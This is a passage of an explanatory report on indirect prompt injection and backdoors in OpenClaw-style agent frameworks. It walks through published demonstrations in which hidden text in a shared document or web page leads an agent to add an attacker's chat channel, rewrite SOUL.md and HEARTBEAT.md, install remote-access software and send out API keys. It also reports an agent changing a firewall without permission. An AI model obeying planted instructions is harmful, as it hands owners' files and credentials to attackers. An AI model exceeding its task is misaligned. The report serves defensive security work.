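# Indirect prompt injection and backdoor risks in open-source LLM agent frameworks

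## How open-source agents work and where outside text enters

An agent framework is software that connects a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to tools, accounts, messages and memory. The model takes in text and produces text, and the framework turns some of that output into actions, such as running a command on the user's computer or sending an email from the user's account. Open-source agent frameworks spread quickly in early 2026. People generally run them on their own machines, with their own passwords and permissions.

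To be useful, such an agent has to read untrusted content, meaning text its user did not write or vouch for, such as an email or a web page. Indirect prompt injection happens when an attacker places instructions in that content and the model follows them as if the user had given them. The result may be a single harmful action or a backdoor, a lasting way for the attacker to regain access.

### OpenClaw and Hermes Agent

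The best-known of these frameworks is OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that people use through WhatsApp, Telegram and similar apps. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published its first code in November 2025 as Warelay, a small tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. It was renamed CLAWDIS in December, Clawdbot in January, Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw on 30 January, according to the version history traced in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (Willison, 2026). *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) attributes the change to Moltbot to a trademark dispute. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the project would move to a foundation (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). That foundation is now an American non-profit, and Steinberger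 still makes the technical decisions, according to OpenClaw. Version 2.0, which TechSpot identifies as release 2026.8.1, came out at the end of August 2026.

Security tests of OpenClaw from February 2026 describe software that has since changed a great deal, sometimes under a name the project no longer uses. According to OpenClaw's release announcement, before version 2.0 the project had shipped 106 releases in 230 days, and version 2.0 alone contained about half of all the code changes it had ever accepted. By October, the project had released *v2026.10.1*.

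It is harder to say how many people run it. Willison noted 196,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub by mid-February, and *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) put the figure above 330,000 a few months later. But stars are bookmarks, and many people who star a project never install it. The foundation claims 4.5 million new agents every week but does not explain how it counts them.

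Hermes Agent, from the company Nous Research, is a second large open-source project with much the same design. Its advertised features include persistent memory, skills that the agent writes for itself, and a gateway to Telegram, Discord, Slack and other services. Smaller projects of this kind include NanoClaw, which runs everything in isolated containers by default. Willison observed in February 2026 that "Claw" was becoming a general word for agents that run on personal hardware, take orders through messaging apps and schedule their own work.

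### The parts of an agent framework

Suwansathit et al. and Wang et al. both divide OpenClaw into seven components, but they draw the boundaries differently. This section covers only the parts that outside text passes through.

People talk to the agent through message channels. OpenClaw has an adapter for each messaging service, and had 15 when Suwansathit and colleagues examined it. The adapter checks each message's sender against a list of people the owner has allowed, then passes the message to the gateway, OpenClaw's central process. The gateway authenticates connections, keeps each conversation's messages in order and routes requests between the agent and its tools.

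The model is usually separate from the framework. OpenClaw, for example, sends text to GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or a model on the owner's machine, and receives text back. The model retains nothing between calls, so the framework has to supply everything relevant each time. All the text the model receives in one call is its context window, and most of what a framework does is select that text.

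Tools turn the model's output into action. OpenClaw's core tools read, write and edit files and run commands. Others search the web, fetch pages and control a browser. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and its inputs. The framework then carries out the call.

A skill is an add-on package of written instructions, and sometimes code, that the agent uses to do a task. Owners can write their own or install other people's from ClawHub, the project's public registry. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the framework trusts a loaded skill's instructions as much as the owner's.

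The framework also keeps the agent's identity, rules and memory in persistent files, which it reloads in later sessions. OpenClaw's documentation describes these as ordinary text files that the user can edit. Separate files hold operating instructions, the agent's persona and boundaries, a profile of the user, and a long-term summary of what the agent should remember. The files are in the agent's working folder, and the agent can also change them using its tools for writing and editing files.

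Finally, the agent can work when nobody is talking to it. OpenClaw's *Automation* describes jobs that run at an exact time and a "heartbeat", a turn the agent takes every 30 minutes by default to check things like the inbox and calendar. Owners can also write standing orders, which give the agent permanent authority for a defined kind of work and are also stored in the persistent files.

### One request, from message to action

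Suppose the owner of an OpenClaw agent attaches a supplier's report to a Telegram message and asks for a summary. The request is harmless and does come from the owner.

1. The Telegram adapter checks the owner's account against the allowed list, works out which conversation the message belongs to and places it in the gateway's queue. This check settles who sent the message. It cannot settle who wrote the attachment. In a group chat, other members' words can also enter the context window along with the owner's.

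2. The gateway starts a run of the agent, and OpenClaw begins to assemble the context window. Its built-in rules go in first: guidance on using tools, a short safety reminder, the location of the working folder. It then lists the available skills, giving each one's name, description and file location. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the full instructions of a skill enter only if the model opens its file. Either way, this is text that a third party may have written and that the owner may never have read.

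3. The persistent files follow. By default OpenClaw includes up to 12,000 characters from each file and 60,000 in total. The project's own pages disagree on whether this happens at every turn or only at the first turn of a session, but on both accounts a new session starts with these files in view. If an earlier task let a stranger's words into one of them, those words enter here, among the owner's rules.

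4. Next comes the supplier's report, the plainest case of untrusted content in the whole sequence. OpenClaw extracts the text, puts boundary markers around it and labels it as external. It also strips out strings that some self-hosted models would mistake for the start of a new speaker's turn, as OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* explains. The label helps only if the model heeds it, because the label is text as well.

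5. OpenClaw sends the assembled text to the model. The model may answer straight away with a summary, or it may produce a tool call, for instance to fetch an annex that the report links to. OpenClaw handles file reads and web fetches itself and forwards shell commands, through the gateway, to a process on the owner's machine. Under the defaults for a single trusted owner, that process runs commands without asking for approval.

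6. The result of the tool call goes back into the context window, and OpenClaw calls the model again. A fetched page brings in a new author whom the owner may never have heard of. The same goes for search results, other emails and log files. Steps 5 and 6 repeat until the model has an answer.

7. The gateway delivers the summary through Telegram, and OpenClaw saves a transcript of the session. Along the way the model may have written a note to memory or scheduled a follow-up. If the note draws on the report, some of the supplier's text has now outlived the request.

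How long outside text can affect the agent depends on where it is stored. The report itself stays in one conversation. A daily memory note normally enters the context window only when the model searches for it, although OpenClaw can load recent notes automatically after a plain reset. The long-term memory file is loaded without a search. Through normal use of the agent, a sentence from a document can therefore move from a conversation, where it lasts minutes, to the long-term memory file, where it stays until somebody deletes it.

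Scheduled jobs run without the owner starting them. A heartbeat that checks the inbox puts strangers' emails in front of the model while the owner is asleep, along with the full context of the main conversation. OpenClaw can also start the agent whenever a new email arrives. It then gives each message a separate session, which keeps the email away from other conversations but doesn't remove the agent's tools. The project's developers advise owners to send untrusted mail to a dedicated reading agent with restricted tools. In Hermes Agent, scheduled jobs run in fresh sessions with no memory of the current chat, according to Nous Research's *Automate Anything with Cron*. The guide describes a website monitor in which a script runs before the agent does, and its output becomes part of the agent's context. A fresh session limits what a hostile page could expose from earlier chats, but the page's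 text still reaches the agent with nobody watching.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker messages the agent. For example, if an owner puts an agent in a public Discord channel, a visitor might tell it to ignore the owner's rules and post the contents of its working folder. A strict list of allowed senders blocks most of these attacks because the attacker needs a way to message the agent.

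In indirect prompt injection, the attacker never contacts the agent. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions to disclose what is in the agent's context or change its task. *Not what you've signed up for*, an early systematic account of this attack by Kai Greshake and colleagues in 2023, showed that once an application feeds retrieved text to a model, an attacker only has to plant instructions in a source the application is likely to retrieve. OpenClaw's developers acknowledge that even if only the owner can message their agent, anything it reads can carry hostile instructions.

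Jailbreaking is a different problem from indirect prompt injection, although people often use the terms loosely. It means getting a model to produce something that its developer trained it to refuse, as when a chatbot's user asks for a nerve agent recipe and disguises the request as dialogue for a novel. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect injection. The action that an injection's attacker wants may also look ordinary. Agents routinely forward files for their owners, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not obviously help when the request is to forward a file to the wrong person.

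OpenClaw's *Security trust model* puts limits on who may talk to the agent first, limits on where it may act second, and reliance on the model last, because the maintainers assume that somebody will manage to manipulate the model. Under the same policy, they close a vulnerability report without action if it shows only that injected text steered the model, without getting past a permission rule, a login or a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what the agent's commands can reach). This is reasonable from their side, since no patch to the framework can make a model immune, but it means that the project's published list of flaws leaves out much of what a user would call an attack.

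### Three kinds of backdoor

A backdoor remains after the event that created it, so an injected instruction that disappears with the conversation is not one. In agent systems, a backdoor can remain in three quite different places.

| Kind | Where it lives | What removes it | After a restart | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-level backdoor | The agent's settings or persistent files, including skills | Restoring settings and files from a clean copy | Remains | Usually remains |
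| Host-level backdoor | The computer itself, outside the agent | Removing the hostile software or reinstalling the system | Usually remains | Remains |
| Model-level backdoor | The model's weights, the numbers that training produces | Replacing the model | Remains | Gone, unless the new model derives from the old one |

An agent-level backdoor is a lasting change to an agent's settings or persistent files that lets an outsider keep directing the agent. Restarting OpenClaw does not remove the backdoor, because the framework loads the same files again. Changing the model sometimes helps, because a more careful model might ignore a sentence planted in a memory file, but an altered setting works with any model.

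An attacker could realistically make a lasting change through an agent's settings. OpenClaw gives the agent a tool for adjusting its own configuration, and a guard is supposed to stop the model from changing sensitive settings. According to *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, the guard relied on a manually updated list of protected settings that had fallen out of date as the software grew. An attacker who influenced a model with access to the tool could have made lasting changes to how the agent ran commands or forwarded credentials. The entry establishes that the code had this flaw, but it is not evidence that anyone exploited it.

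A host-level backdoor is software that gives an intruder remote access to the computer itself. Criminals were installing such backdoors long before language models existed, but an agent that can run commands can be tricked into installing one. The intruder then keeps access to the computer even if the owner deletes OpenClaw. The backdoor usually starts whenever the computer does, so a restart seldom removes it.

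A model-level backdoor is behaviour trained into a model's weights that appears only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. Whoever trains or alters the model can add one, and so can an outsider who plants poisoned text where a developer will collect it as training data, such as on the public web. The behaviour is already in the weights when the owner connects the model, so the agent's files contain nothing unusual. Restarting the agent doesn't remove the backdoor because the same weights load again. Switching to an unrelated model removes it, but a model made by further training the old one may retain it.

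Using one word for all of these may lead an owner to apply the wrong fix. An owner who blames the model for strange behaviour and switches providers has not removed any remote-access software from the computer, and may well have left a planted rule in the memory file for the new model to read.

### What open source changes

"Open source" describes the framework's code. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent both use the MIT licence, which lets anyone read, change and redistribute the software. Outside researchers can therefore trace how a message reaches a command, as Suwansathit and colleagues did, and attackers can do the same. The OpenClaw Foundation lists NVIDIA's NemoClaw and Microsoft's Scout among the products built on OpenClaw, so a flaw in the shared code may affect people who never installed OpenClaw.

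Owners of an open framework can use almost any model with it. OpenClaw's developers advise using the latest and strongest model for any agent that can use tools, because smaller and older models are easier to manipulate. Owners can ignore this advice, and a small model on their own hardware costs less. A claim that OpenClaw resisted an attack is therefore incomplete without the name of the model it was running. Third-party skills add to the variation, since two owners with the same version and model may have loaded different instructions.

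The largest change is probably that users run the software themselves. A company that hosts an assistant can correct a flaw for all its customers at once and look for attacks across all of them. With OpenClaw, each owner decides when to update, who may message the agent and what it may access, and the sandbox is off by default. Sharing an agent increases the risk, because everyone who can message it shares its authority to use tools. The developers say that people who do not trust one another need separate gateways.

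OpenClaw's code is open, but many owners connect it to a commercial model such as Claude or GPT, whose weights are private. OpenClaw then sends the contents of the context window from the owner's machine to the provider's servers. Even when a model's weights are public, nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code. Closed assistants are also exposed to indirect injection because they read web pages and email. Some can also run scheduled tasks, which Anthropic added to its Cowork agent in February 2026. A user can inspect OpenClaw's code to see which words it passes to the model and how it labels them. But the model, open or closed, still receives the owner's words and strangers' words in the same context window, although the foundation describes its goal as an agent that "answers to you and you alone".

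## Why a model cannot be the only guard between instructions and data

Many security researchers think that a language model which reads strangers' text should not decide by itself what an agent may do with its owner's files, accounts and messages. Their argument has four premises:

1. Instructions and data reach the model as one sequence of text.
2. The model learned to tell them apart in training, so it can fail.
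3. An attacker can choose the text and can try again after a failure.
4. The agent acts with its owner's authority.

If these points hold, access control (the rules on who may read, change or send what) cannot depend on the model alone. An owner can still want the most resistant model available as one guard among several.

### One sequence of text

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. When OpenClaw sends the owner's request together with a supplier's report, the model receives both as a single sequence of tokens and predicts a likely next token. Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) describes everything as getting "glued together into a sequence of tokens".

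Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. A careless shop website might build its query by pasting a visitor's search text into an SQL command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a product name can then change the command and perhaps read the whole customer table. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database treats that text as a value, so nothing the visitor types can change the command.

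In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, David C, a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre, grants that the two attacks look alike. For example, a recruiter's system might use a model to score CVs, and a candidate might hide a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it. As in SQL injection, the system then treats data as an instruction.

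Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but the same fix does not work. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database engine processes commands and values differently, which gives programmers a boundary to enforce. A language model has no such boundary because it only predicts the next token. David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection, and considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous for anyone planning defences. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them, and it took years of breaches before safer defaults made it rare. David C fears a similar wave as developers build language models into most applications.

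*Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) explains that model providers use special tokens to mark where the system's instructions, the user's message and a tool's result begin, and that most providers now filter forged copies of these tokens out of incoming text. A database cannot run what arrives in the blank in a query, but a model can still act on text marked as a tool's result, and whether it does depends on its training.

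### How well models have learned the difference

Even researchers who build the separation of instructions and data into a model's architecture have to measure how well it works, which is unnecessary for parameterised queries. The test in *ASIDE* (2025), one such proposal, uses 9,160 pairs of instructions and data, and adds an unrelated instruction, called a probe, to one or the other. A model scores well if it carries out the probes in the instructions and ignores those in the data.

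Newer models resist injection far better than older ones. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* describes a three-week competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, with rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that single attempts against a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded 0.1% of the time on a benchmark that Gray Swan had built from attacks in its competitions. Given these results, it is reasonable to ask whether a learned separation between instructions and data might soon be good enough.

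How well a model resists prompt injection depends heavily on the attacker. The benchmark replays attacks that people wrote against other models. Gray Swan also trained an AI attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. In this test of Fable 5.1, the attacker succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers the test very generous to the attacker, which had practised on the same scenarios. All the successes came from the roughly 64% of requests that Anthropic's safety filters had redirected to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, which is impressive but doesn't protect an owner whose request is redirected.

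*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) more carefully isolated the model's ability to separate instructions from data. The Google DeepMind team built 100 scenarios in which an agent does an ordinary job, such as booking a tutoring session, and an attacker tries to make it call an unrelated tool, such as one that logs a blood-pressure reading. The attacker's goals did not have to be harmful. A model might refuse to send a password to a stranger because it recognises the danger, without noticing that the request came from the data rather than the user. When the goal is harmless, the model cannot rely on recognising danger to resist the attack.

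The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 tries per scenario. When weaker Gemini models were the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 tries in all 100 scenarios. When Argon was also the attacker, the defending Argon resisted the first 150 tries in 87 scenarios and all 320 in 66. Three open-weight models, of the kind an OpenClaw owner might choose to save money, each resisted the first 150 tries in 1 to 5 scenarios. The results describe the Gemini models alone, without the extra defences that Google normally puts around them.

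Clearer labels have not stopped these attacks either. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested spotlighting, which separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers, much as OpenClaw marks external content. It also tested prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Today's models would probably do better with the same labels, but the DeepMind results suggest that attackers improve as models do.

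### What repeated attempts add up to

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, because (1 − *p*)^*n* is the chance that they all fail. If *p* is 0.1%, an attacker has about a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, 50% in 693 and 63% in 1,000.

Attempts can take very little effort. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises one of them. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, calls stopping 99% of attacks a failing grade in application security because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

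Real attempts are not independent, however, so the 63% can be too high or too low. If a thousand agents run the same model and receive the same email, they will tend to all resist it or all fall for it. With a 0.1% chance for each agent, the expected number of hijacked agents is still one, but the likelier outcomes are none or a great many. A large collection of attacks from security testers may also contain the same attack many times over, as Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

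Some targets are also much harder than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Apparently the attacker soon broke most of the scenarios it would ever break.

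Repeated attacks become more effective when attackers learn from earlier tries. Argon resisted all of the first 150 tries in 87% of the DeepMind scenarios. If every try had the same independent chance of success, Argon would have resisted all 320 tries in about 74% of scenarios, but it did so in only 66%. The attacking agents could see their earlier results and one another's best attempts, so their later tries were probably better than their first ones.

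Outside the laboratory, attackers usually cannot practise on the exact agent they want to hijack, and Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely. David C advises developers to log failed tool calls, which may reveal someone still refining an attack. For these reasons, the formula cannot predict what happens when people send one agent 6,000 hostile emails, as they did in an open challenge. But it does show why a low success rate for single attempts is weak evidence of safety.

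### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into misusing its own. For example, a printing service might be able to write to any folder on an office computer. If a clerk who has no access to the payroll folder asks the service to save a document there, it does so because it checks only its own permissions. The usual fix is to make the service check the requester's permissions.

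An agent is in the same position as the printing service. The supplier who wrote the report has no rights on the owner's computer, but the agent has the owner's rights. If the report leads the agent to open a private file, the operating system allows it because the request comes from the owner's account. The usual fix is hard to apply because it requires knowing who is making the request. Both the owner's words and the supplier's influence the model before it produces a tool call, and the call doesn't record whose words mattered. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and suggests that developers assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use.

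Willison and Baibhav Bista proposed that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. David C endorses this rule. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only the tools its owner would give a stranger. The rule would prevent much of what people want from an assistant, such as reading an invoice and then paying it.

Human assistants fall for tricks too, and companies still give them access to mailboxes and bank accounts. Models may even do better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid programmers worked with Anthropic's coding agent and approved or rejected its commands. At one point the researchers replaced the text of a command with something plainly dangerous. The programmers caught 13.6% of these commands, while an automated classifier caught 89% of them. The programmers'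 catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Their own files were not at risk, so real owners may be more careful, but probably not careful enough, since users of the product approve 97% of its permission requests.

This is a good reason not to rely on human approval alone, but it doesn't make the model a sufficient guard. Companies set spending limits and require a second signature for large payments rather than relying only on a human assistant's judgement. A con artist has to deceive each human assistant separately, but thousands of agents may run on the same model, and a text that hijacks one may well hijack the rest.

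### Limits that ordinary code can enforce

The software around a model can still protect an agent by blocking the model's actions. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks by an adaptive AI attacker on nine defence set-ups protecting secrets that the researchers had given to a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The filter's task was fairly easy, though, because a program can check text for a secret much more readily than it can judge whether the owner would have wanted a particular email sent.

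Ordinary code has flaws as well. Anthropic restricts which web addresses Claude's page-fetching tool may visit, to prevent injected instructions from sending data out in the address. In July 2026 Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul found a gap in those rules and extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by removing one permission. A programmer can state exactly what such a fix forbids, which is not possible when the fix is further training of a model.

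A second model that checks the first is a useful guard, but it shares some of the first one's weaknesses. In a test by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models with Anthropic's automated classifier switched on. The attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and even 720 independent failures would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%. According to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026), the researcher Johann Rehberger had by late August 2026 reported an attack on the same product that he says works 80% of the time, although arguably the model never followed a planted instruction. Anthropic says the classifier does not eliminate risk.

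How much protective code an agent needs depends on how much harm a failure could do. An agent that only summarises public web pages, with no access to files or accounts, can reasonably rely on its model as the only guard. If an agent can run commands on its owner's computer, there is reason to set fixed limits on its actions. Some designs go further and enforce the separation of instructions from data in code.

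### The lethal trifecta and a case it misses

Willison's best-known advice is to avoid giving an agent the "lethal trifecta" of abilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can plant an instruction in the content that makes such an agent collect the private data and send it to the attacker. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that had all three abilities in one tool, because it could read public comments that anyone may write, open private code and publish changes.

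Removing any one ability prevents this kind of theft, and Willison thinks outside communication is usually the easiest to give up. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. Injected text can still reach the model, and OpenAI says this text could still affect an answer's accuracy.

Suppose a web page leads an agent to delete its owner's files. The attacker doesn't need to know what the files contained, and nothing leaves the computer, so blocking all outside communication would not have prevented the deletion. Kurakin and colleagues give a similar example, in which hidden instructions in an online document cause an email assistant to delete the user's messages.

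This shows that owners should not treat the trifecta as a complete safety checklist, though it does not contradict Willison's own claim, which was about stealing data. Security specialists usually distinguish confidentiality (keeping data private), integrity (keeping it correct) and availability (keeping the system working). *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets defence goals for each. The trifecta addresses confidentiality, but a deletion damages integrity and availability. To cause one, an attacker needs only untrusted content and one destructive tool.

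An agent can cause damage without an attacker. Deng and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that was asked for a basic security check but also changed the firewall and restarted services without permission, which left the system unreachable. Each step looked defensible on its own. Willison treats such accidents as a separate problem from injection and worries more about injection, but the same measures help with both, because an agent that cannot delete files or change a firewall will not do so by mistake or on an attacker's instructions.

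A backdoor can also start without any data leaving the system. If a document causes an agent to write a new rule into its memory file, that rule corrupts the agent's own instructions.

### Instructions that an agent can rewrite

Computer security has an old rule against mixing instructions and data, called W^X or "write xor execute". A region of memory may be open to changes or may be run as instructions, but not both at once, so an intruder who manages to put data into memory cannot get the computer to run it. McCauley and colleagues at the security firm HiddenLayer apply the rule to OpenClaw and find that OpenClaw breaks it, because the agent can edit its own persistent files and skills.

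An agent that learns has to break the rule in some form. If its owner says "never book me a flight before nine", the agent must record this somewhere that will influence later bookings, or the owner will have to repeat it every time. By recording it, the agent rewrites its own instructions, as the owner wanted. Storing the sentence as a fact about the owner and telling the model that facts are not instructions would not solve the problem, because the model would again have to keep the two apart. Hermes Agent goes further and writes new skills for itself.

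McCauley and colleagues suggest a compromise in which software that the agent cannot bypass protects its core instructions, tools and skills, and the owner must approve any change to them. The owner might still approve a planted rule, since Anthropic's figures show that users approve 97% of requests to run a single command. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, which gives some reason to think that people look harder at rarer and larger decisions. Many of those rejections probably concern the plan's quality rather than its safety, so it is uncertain how many planted rules an owner would catch.

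## Demonstrations that a document or web page can open a backdoor

Researchers could hijack an agent through a web page more than two years before OpenClaw existed. Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, split a broad goal into smaller tasks and worked through them, usually with OpenAI's GPT-4. Positive Security's *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023) describes how a request to summarise a website led Auto-GPT to run the researchers' code. The site looked harmless to human visitors but contained hidden instructions that reached the agent. The researchers spent about a day improving these instructions and report a success rate above 90%, though they don't say how many attempts they made.

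Auto-GPT asked its user to approve each command, a safeguard that OpenClaw later lacked by default. The user could turn this off or approve several steps in advance. In the demonstration, Auto-GPT announced a three-step plan, the user trusted it and approved the steps in advance, and the agent then departed from the plan. Some installations also had a flaw that let the hostile code escape from its container to the host computer when the user next restarted Auto-GPT. The developers fixed this flaw in version 0.4.3, two weeks after Positive Security first reported it. They had no fix for the injection, which affected every version, and the researchers knew of no reliable one.

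### Zenity Labs: from a shared document to remote access

Zenity sells security products for AI agents. In early February 2026, its research team published an attack on OpenClaw that started with a document and gave the attacker control of the computer. Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* stresses that the attack needed no software vulnerability, because every step used something OpenClaw was designed to do.

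The victim in the demonstration is an employee who installs OpenClaw on a work computer, with a model such as GPT-5.2. The employee connects it to the company's Slack workspace, to give it tasks by chat, and to Google Workspace, to let it read email, calendars and documents. OpenClaw offered the Google connection as a built-in skill early in setup. Nothing the employee has done is unusual, and there is no backdoor yet, but anyone who can share a document with the employee can now put text in front of an agent that runs commands on the employee's computer.

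The attacker's document starts with ordinary business text and has hidden instructions further down. When OpenClaw reads the document for a task the employee gave it, the model also follows the hidden instructions. This step uses only the agent's ability to read documents. Zenity calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee does not have to open a malicious link or approve anything. The researchers withheld the injection text, so outsiders cannot repeat this step exactly.

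The hidden instructions lead OpenClaw to add a new chat channel, a feature owners normally use to reach their agent from another messaging app. OpenClaw connects to a Telegram bot the attacker has already created and adds the attacker's account to the list of allowed senders. This gives the attacker an agent-level backdoor, because the gateway now accepts messages from that account. The attacker can then send plain requests with no hidden text. In the videos, the attacker lists the files on the employee's desktop, copies files to an outside server and deletes the originals.

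Deleting the document or disconnecting Slack would not shut out the attacker, who no longer uses either. The company would also have trouble noticing the attacker, whose messages do not pass through the services it monitors. Removing the Telegram channel would end the access unless the attacker had already used it to set up another way in, but it would not restore the deleted files or make the copied ones secret again.

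The attacker then uses the Telegram channel to change SOUL.md, the persistent file that describes the agent's persona and boundaries, so that the agent fetches further instructions from the attacker's server. In case the employee restores the file, the attacker also has OpenClaw create a scheduled task in Windows that rewrites SOUL.md every two minutes. These steps rely on the agent's ability to edit files and run commands, and on the Windows feature that people use to schedule tasks such as backups.

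This is still an agent-level backdoor, since the attacker controls the computer only through the agent, but part of it is now outside OpenClaw. Removing the Telegram channel no longer ends the attacker's influence. Restoring the agent's settings and files from a clean copy, the usual remedy, would work for two minutes at most. The owner would also have to find and delete the Windows task, which they could easily miss if they searched only OpenClaw's folders.

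Finally, the attacker has OpenClaw download and run a remote-access program, again using the agent's normal abilities. The researchers used this host-level backdoor to browse the victim's files and copy sensitive data. They add that an intruder could also steal passwords, move to other computers on the network or install ransomware, but they did not demonstrate these. The program would keep running even if the victim removed the Telegram channel, repaired SOUL.md and uninstalled OpenClaw.

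In this attack, hidden text has to deceive the model only once, when OpenClaw adds the channel. Every later request comes from a sender the gateway recognises. The model might still refuse to delete files or run an unknown program because the request looks dangerous, but it would have no reason to think the request came from a stranger. The best place to stop the attack is therefore the first change of settings. According to OSV's *OpenClaw* notice on protected settings, the developers have since extended the guard on settings that an agent may change, in version 2026.4.20.

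### HiddenLayer: from a web page to a periodic task

In a demonstration published on 3 February 2026, McCauley and colleagues at the security firm HiddenLayer had a user ask OpenClaw to summarise a web page that contained hidden instructions. Parts of these imitated OpenClaw's internal formatting, which made the attack more reliable. The model followed the instructions and ran a command that downloaded and executed a script from the researchers' server. OpenClaw neither asked the user to approve the command nor ran it in a sandbox.

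By then the researchers could do anything the user's own account could do, including installing a host-level backdoor. To show further weaknesses in OpenClaw's design, their script instead only added lines to HEARTBEAT.md, the persistent file that lists what the agent should do at each half-hourly heartbeat.

The added lines directed the agent to check the researchers' server for new tasks and carry out any they had posted. For convenience, the researchers also made the agent check the server whenever the user greeted it. This agent-level backdoor needs no new chat channel or remote-access program.

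One of the posted tasks made OpenClaw send the researchers all of the user's API keys and tokens, which programs use in place of passwords to log in to other services. OpenClaw kept these in an unencrypted file. Taking down the original web page would not have closed the backdoor, because the agent no longer needed the page. Removing the added lines from HEARTBEAT.md would have closed it, but the stolen keys would have worked until the user cancelled them.

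A user would probably not have noticed the agent's visits to the server. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) explains that the chat interface does not display these periodic runs, or the tools the agent uses during them, by default. If a run ends without an alert, the user sees nothing. This is a sensible default because few people want a message every half hour saying there is no new mail, but it also helps hide an intruder's activity.

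### How the two attacks differ

A shared document suits an attacker targeting a particular company or person. A web page can affect any agent that reads it, but the attacker has less control over who the victims are. Both teams regarded the entry point as interchangeable, which makes this difference less important. Zenity Labs lists emails, calendar invitations, web pages, skills and other people's chat messages as alternatives, and McCauley and colleagues say they chose a web page for simplicity.

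The backdoors also depend on the model to different degrees. HiddenLayer's works only if the model carries out each task sent from an outside server, and the model can refuse any of them. In Zenity's attack, the new chat channel makes the attacker an allowed sender, so a careful model has fewer signs of an attack to detect. The remote-access program runs without the model.

The most obvious safeguard missing in HiddenLayer's attack was a request for approval, which might have made a user who had asked for a summary wonder why the agent wanted to run a script. However, Auto-GPT did ask for approval, and the user in Positive Security's hypothetical scenario gave it in advance. Anthropic's figures also suggest that programmers approve commands readily. A sandbox would have protected the computer better, because it would have kept the script away from most of the system even if the user had approved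 it.

Sandboxing commands might not have stopped the first step in Zenity's attack, which changed OpenClaw's own settings, but it would have made the later steps harder, particularly the Windows task and the remote-access program. In *OpenClaw or Open Door?*, Underhill (2026) recommends requiring explicit approval whenever an agent adds a chat channel or changes its settings or persistent files. People rarely add chat channels, so a request to approve one would stand out more than another request to run a command.

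The two teams disagree about what protection OpenClaw already had. Zenity Labs saw no safeguards designed to detect or block indirect injection and concluded that OpenClaw relied on the model's training. McCauley and colleagues found that OpenClaw put warning labels around some outside text, including fetched web pages and Gmail messages. They got past the labels and thought the labels covered only a small part of the problem. Zenity's document came through the Google Workspace skill, which may not have applied any labels, so both teams could be right about what they tested.

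HiddenLayer also found that OpenClaw sent text to the model from many places in its code, so an outside company would have had no single point at which to install a filter for hostile instructions.

### How MITRE classified the OpenClaw cases

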